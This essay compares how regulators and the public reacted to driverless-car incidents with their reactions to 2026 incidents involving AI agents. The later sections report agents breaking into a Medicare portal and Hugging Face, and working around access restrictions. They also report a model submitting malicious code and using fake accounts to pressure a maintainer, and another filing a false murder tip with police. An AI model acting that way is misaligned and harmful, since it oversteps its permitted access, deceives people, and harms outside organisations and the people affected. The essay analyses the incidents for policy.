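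On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, finding "an imminent hazard to public safety". The restriction applies to both its commercial and driverless-testing permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo must show that its cars can reliably recognise construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before they can return. Waymo says the Route 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries. By the end of the month, it had issued two more recalls on a single day, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

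The DMV had used the same permit power against Cruise, but this time it acted faster and more narrowly. It acted six days after the Route 101 incident and let Waymo keep carrying passengers on city streets. A repeated fault in Waymo's own cars is enough to explain the decision, without assuming lingering distrust from 2023. Waymo then also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. Uber, by contrast, had left California for Arizona in 2016.

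Federal officials have sometimes treated driverless cars as a group. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the whole industry about a "clear pattern" of cars driving into emergency scenes and blocking ambulances and firefighters. But his complaint was based on many incidents, and the agency's next step was to arrange meetings with the companies. That same month, Jonathan Adkins, who runs the association of state highway safety offices, warned against "overreactions caused by a single viral video", according to Smart Cities Dive.

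### Fear of riding in a driverless car

The motoring association AAA regularly asks American drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car.

| AAA survey | Afraid to ride | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | |
| Late 2017 | 63% | Months before Tempe |
| April 2018 | 73% | Weeks after Tempe |
| Early 2019 | 71% | |
| Early 2022 | 55% | |
| Early 2023 | 68% | Months before San Francisco |
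| Early 2024 | 66% | Months after San Francisco |
| Early 2025 | 61% | |

The ten-point rise in spring 2018 is the best evidence that a single crash made people warier of self-driving cars in general, but the Uber crash may not have caused all of it. Five days after Herzberg died, a Tesla on Autopilot crashed in Mountain View, California, killing its driver, and people surveyed in April could easily have had both deaths in mind. Much of the increase remained a year after the Uber crash, though fear was still below its early 2017 level.

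There was no such jump after the San Francisco crash. In AAA's survey a few months later, the share of frightened drivers was two points lower than in the previous survey, and it fell further the year after. The steepest rise in the table, 13 points, came in the year before the crash. National surveys could miss a strong reaction in San Francisco, and fear might have fallen faster without the crash.

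A robotaxi company can also survive widespread fear. Waymo needs only enough riders in the cities it serves, so most of the country could refuse to get into its cars without doing it much harm. That fear would matter more if it affected how people voted, but there is little sign that it does.

### Blame in experiments

Experiments can test reactions more cleanly than surveys can, because psychologists can change one detail of an accident and keep the rest the same. Their results on blame are mixed. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) describes two such experiments. In the first, by Hong, 248 people read about car accidents in which the victim either survived or died. Participants blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver, and more so when the victim died. In the second, by Stuart and Kneer, 513 people took part, and they blamed an AI less than a human or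 a corporation for a decision that ended in harm.

The public's reaction may depend partly on whether a human was also at fault. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked people about imaginary cases in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. Participants put more blame on whichever had made an error, but if both had, they blamed the human more. The researchers expected the public to under-react to faults in such cars and suggested that federal law might have to make up for it. Three of them, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, had warned in 2017 that the public would overreact to self-driving crashes.

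In *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues asked participants about accidents that were entirely another driver's fault. Participants held the maker of an automated car more liable than the driver or the maker of a human-driven car in the same position. The researchers think this is because an automated car stands out, which leads people to imagine what it could have done to avoid the accident.

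Both findings fit the responses to the two crashes. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged only the safety operator. In San Francisco, where the car had no operator, the first news reports blamed only the robotaxi. These cases suggest that a company is more exposed to blame when its car has no human operator, though two crashes can't confirm this.

### Spillover in experiments

Those studies are about blame for a single accident. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) tested whether distrust spreads from one AI to others. Manoli and colleagues summarise it as 13 experiments about wrong decisions in government welfare programmes, with more than 3,000 people recruited online. When an AI made the mistake, participants lowered their opinion of other AIs with similar jobs. A human official's mistake did less to lower their opinion of other officials.

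Manoli and colleagues extended this from mistakes to misconduct. Their participants read about an office assistant, described as either a human or an AI, that deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind with its work. This harmed its co-workers. In a comparison version, the assistant downloaded ordinary software by the normal procedure. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and others of its kind were to act immorally.

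The first study, with 720 participants, compared chatbot assistants with human personal assistants. After reading about the bad chatbot, people rated chatbot assistants in general at 3.93, against 2.74 in the comparison group. For human assistants, the ratings were 3.49 and 2.67. Spillover occurred in both cases, and the difference in its size was not statistically significant.

In the second study, with 684 participants, the researchers called the assistant Ezal and asked about all AIs and all humans. One bad AI raised the rating of AIs in general from 2.51 to 3.61, while one bad human raised the rating of humans in general only from 4.05 to 4.15. This gap is the double standard in the paper's title. It is statistically clear but modest. Its partial eta squared is 0.04, which means it explains about 4% of the variation left after the study's other factors. The researchers suspect that people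 see AIs as much alike but know from experience how much humans differ.

Participants became more suspicious of AIs after reading about Ezal's misconduct, but they still rated AIs in general as less likely to act immorally than humans in general, a result that the paper's title obscures.

### Why distrust may not reach policy or use

The experiments measure opinions minutes after people read a story. Manoli and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether the effects last for weeks or months. A regulator can take years to write a rule, and a feeling that fades before then will have little effect on it. Fear was still high a year after the Tempe crash, yet NHTSA refused to make self-assessments compulsory.

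Participants also knew almost nothing about the AI beyond the story. Naming it Ezal did not stop the spillover, but Ezal had no history and no competitors. A San Franciscan in late 2023 might have ridden in a Waymo or watched hundreds of them pass without incident. That experience gives people a reason to distinguish between companies, and Waymo had a strong commercial interest in helping them do so.

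The law also distinguishes between companies. The DMV issues permits to individual companies, and NHTSA orders recalls of particular vehicles for particular defects. An official who distrusts the whole industry can still act quickly only against a company that has given cause. Restraining every company takes a new rule or statute, which the industry and politicians who want its investment can oppose. *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (FleetOwner, 2025) reports that NHTSA's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, defended the looser reporting order of 2025 as a step towards making America "a more welcoming environment" for the technology.

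Some spillover may have gone unseen. Nobody knows how many cities Waymo would serve if the Cruise crash had never happened, or how many investors turned away from smaller companies. But Waymo's growth is hard to reconcile with a backlash strong enough to halt the technology.

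## How authorities and the public have reacted to AI incidents in 2026

In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, and one gave the police a false tip about a murder. Most of this happened while OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing models, and nobody is known to have been physically hurt. By early December, no authority was known to have fined either company or ordered it to stop training or selling a model, and the only halts were voluntary.

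It is still early for penalties. California's utilities commission took more than eight months to fine Cruise, and federal prosecutors took over a year.

### The Medicare breach

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. The agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

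OpenAI noticed the breach only when it reviewed billions of earlier training and evaluation runs, a search it began after the Hugging Face break-in. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, received its first warning on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew of it. OpenAI emailed the warning to an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email about a day and a half later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

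Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed the breach on 23 September in a speech at the United Nations. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*), and he told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed. He also said he did not believe the agent had reached any personal information (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*).

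OpenAI apologised within days for the access and for its handling of it, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, then flew to Sydney and apologised again at a parliamentary inquiry. He said the company had learnt that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). Kwon promised immediate notification in future and a review of tests going back to November 2025, and said OpenAI would support a legal duty to report breaches.

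The government announced its main response on 10 November. It plans an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for breaching safety obligations, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents quickly. It also accepted 18 recommendations from a review it had ordered after the breach. One is to consider criminal law reforms, such as a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. Albanese called the breach "completely unacceptable" but said its direct implications were minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). He did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

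This is a bigger political response than Arizona or NHTSA made to Herzberg's death, but it is still only a plan, with legislation expected to be introduced in 2027. Albanese had announced an office to coordinate AI regulation before anyone in his government knew about the breach. The breach probably strengthened a policy he already favoured, which is roughly the effect Yudkowsky and Soares expect a small disaster to have.

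### Break-ins, a test and a false tip

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, according to law firm Sparke Helmore's guide *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) reported that US Senator Bernie Sanders threatened action in the Senate. In SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'*, some Australian experts instead said Australia needed better control of, and access to, its own AI to prevent future attacks.

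Anthropic then searched its own records and on 30 July disclosed three cases in which Claude, its AI model, had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The test instructions said Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic missed a fourth case, from January, which it found in August and published on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). By then it had scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

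In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, set Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and deliberately gave it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute, which published its first report on the incident on 4 August, says no harm resulted. Because the institute ran the test, it was partly investigating itself.

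On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder, posing as a person who might know something. The tip was marked as spam. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) gives 7 October as the date Anthropic told the police, 81 days after the tip. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and said such cases "involve real victims, grieving families".

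Anthropic described this kind of behaviour in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), two days after telling the police. Claude had also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency and judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

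| Incident | Affected | Disclosure | What stopped or changed | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in security tests, January 2026 case | An outside computer system | Anthropic, publicly after more than seven months | Wider search of transcripts | None known |
| Medicare portal, June | Services Australia | OpenAI, to the agency after 83 days | Review of past tests, promise of immediate notice | Task force, review, planned regulator |
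| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face | OpenAI, publicly the same month | Pause in some training | Threat of Senate action, questions from the EU |
| UK test, July | A software project and its maintainer, among others | The institute, publicly on 4 August | Internet access no longer standard in its cyber tests | The institute's own investigation |
| False tip, July | Philadelphia police | Anthropic, to the police after 81 days | Live internet access in internal evaluations | Police rebuke |

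### Pauses the companies chose

OpenAI has paused some of its work twice. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it announced a slowdown on 18 August, citing the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra, a model it had almost finished, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety rules. The slowdown included a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards), according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026).

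In a second, broader pause from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes what changed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also reviews each model before its staff can use it and again before release.

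Uber kept its test cars off public roads for nine months after the Tempe crash, about 25 times as long as OpenAI's second pause. OpenAI looks hasty by comparison, though its pause followed a containment failure with no reported victim. A few days without training may also set a leading AI company back more, relative to its rivals, than a few weeks off the road set Uber back in 2018.

The decision to restart is more troubling. Uber also chose when to resume, but it needed Pennsylvania's approval to return to Pittsburgh's streets, and Arizona had barred it. OpenAI restarted on its own judgement. Midway through the pause, it had argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document safety before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. But it said it was still working towards full safety cases, and no outside body had to agree that its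 documents were good enough.

After finding that Claude had acted on real websites, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations but did not pause the evaluations themselves. This directly addresses the cause of the false tip. It also makes the tests less realistic, because customers give Claude internet access, and some bad behaviour may now go unseen until after release.

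### Who could have ordered a halt

Cruise needed a permit to run driverless cars, but developers in the United States and the European Union don't need a comparable permit to train an AI model.

The European Commission has the nearest equivalent to the DMV's power to suspend Cruise. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Even €15 million is several times the total Cruise paid in penalties. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. That would be more than four months after OpenAI announced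 the Hugging Face break-in, whereas the DMV took 22 days to suspend Cruise.

The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) that some lawyers think the Commission has no authority over such cases, because the EU's AI Act exempts research. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, but this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that an agent loose on other people's websites was being tested in real-world conditions, and the companies could reply that they never meant to test anything there. The exemption looks weaker for the false tip, because Anthropic had been selling Claude Haiku 4.5 since 2025.

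Even if the Commission wins that argument, its powers are poorly suited to these incidents. The Medicare breach, the Hugging Face break-in and the false tip all happened before 2 August, although the companies' duties under the Act began a year earlier. A ban on selling a model also does little about one still in training and not for sale.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), as passed in 2025, gives developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. But losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls can also count, but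 only if its behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI therefore probably had no duty under SB 53 to report the Medicare breach. If the law did require a report, OpenAI would have been about two weeks late, counting from the day by which its security team had recorded the breach.

There is no general federal duty to report AI incidents, as there is for crashes of driverless cars.

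| Who | Power to halt | Ground | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California DMV, over driverless cars | Suspends or restricts permits | Danger to the public, misrepresentation | Immediate once it decides |
| European Commission | Restricts access to the EU market | Breach of the AI Act | Months, on current form |
| California, under SB 53 | None, only penalties | Failure to publish or report as required | Reports within 15 days, penalties later in court |
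| The developer | Stops its own training, tests or sales | Its own judgement | Seconds, in OpenAI's case |

### What polls can show so far

Repeated surveys of American drivers could show whether fear jumped after each crash. No pollster seems to have published answers to the same question about AI regulation from shortly before and shortly after the 2026 incidents, so nobody can yet say how much the incidents changed opinion.

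Pearlman reports that in an August survey by JWS Research, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity, while 28% were conflicted and 10% unsure. The survey came after OpenAI had announced the Hugging Face break-in but before Albanese revealed the Medicare breach. Australians were already wary, so their wariness shouldn't be attributed to the breach. The August figures will be a useful baseline if JWS Research repeats the survey, though they measure attitudes to AI and not support for any particular rule.

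Support for regulation was already high in the United States. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80% of adults wanted rules for AI safety even if the rules slowed development. That leaves little room for an incident to add supporters. An incident could still make existing supporters care more or vote based on the issue, but this kind of survey question doesn't measure those effects.

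### Whether late disclosure causes the anger

Officials complained about the delay in being told at least as much as about what the AI had done. Albanese called the direct implications of the Medicare breach minor but the wait "way too long". One spam message had done the Philadelphia police little harm, but they were angry that they had heard nothing for months. Australia's planned regulator would be able to penalise slow notification in its own right. This resembles the response to Cruise, which was fined for what it failed to tell the authorities.

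Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry on 6 October that his company would have reported a breach "within a matter of days or sooner". The next day Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about a tip that Claude had sent in July. Orr may have meant within days of discovery, and a company can't report what it hasn't found. But the police also complained about slow detection, and if the reporting period begins only at discovery, companies have an incentive not to look.

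A good deal of evidence suggests that late disclosure alone doesn't explain strong reactions. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in in the month it happened, and that incident still led to a training pause, a threat of Senate action and questions from Brussels. Anthropic took far longer to disclose its January case, which seems to have drawn much less attention. Who the victim is may matter more than when the incident is disclosed. Medicare is a cherished national institution, and a government that learns of an intrusion into its own systems has reason to complain and the means to do so publicly.

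The anger can also fade quickly. Within a week of his speech at the United Nations, Albanese described OpenAI as very constructive and open, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). His government still wanted American AI companies to invest in Australia.

The length of the delay doesn't explain the size of the punishment either. The DMV received Cruise's full video 11 days after the crash. OpenAI waited at least 29 days to tell Australia about a breach it already knew of, but it didn't lose permission to do anything. Cruise's incomplete briefings were arguably worse than silence, but the more important difference is that Australia had no permit to take away.

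### Whether someone has to be hurt

Herzberg had a family, and anyone could picture the injuries of the pedestrian in San Francisco. The incidents of 2026 have no such victim, and few people can identify with a statistics portal. The Philadelphia police seem to have understood that people respond more strongly to human victims when they spoke of grieving families, although the false tip apparently never reached a detective. In 2025 California passed a law on companion chatbots after parents whose teenagers had killed themselves campaigned for one, and their children's stories probably moved legislators more than a data breach would have.

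AI incidents can also prompt serious responses when nobody is injured. Australia is planning a regulator and perhaps a new criminal offence after a breach that hurt nobody. California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways after an incident that Waymo says injured no one. OpenAI halted its most important work over a model's limited internet access.

An identifiable victim isn't enough to make authorities act either, as the lack of new rules after Joshua Brown's death suggests. Similarly, no government is known to have demanded action on behalf of the software maintainer whom Claude Mythos 5 pressured through fake accounts. An injury probably makes the public pay attention sooner and for longer, but whether the activity behind an incident then stops has depended more on whether an authority or the company itself could stop it.
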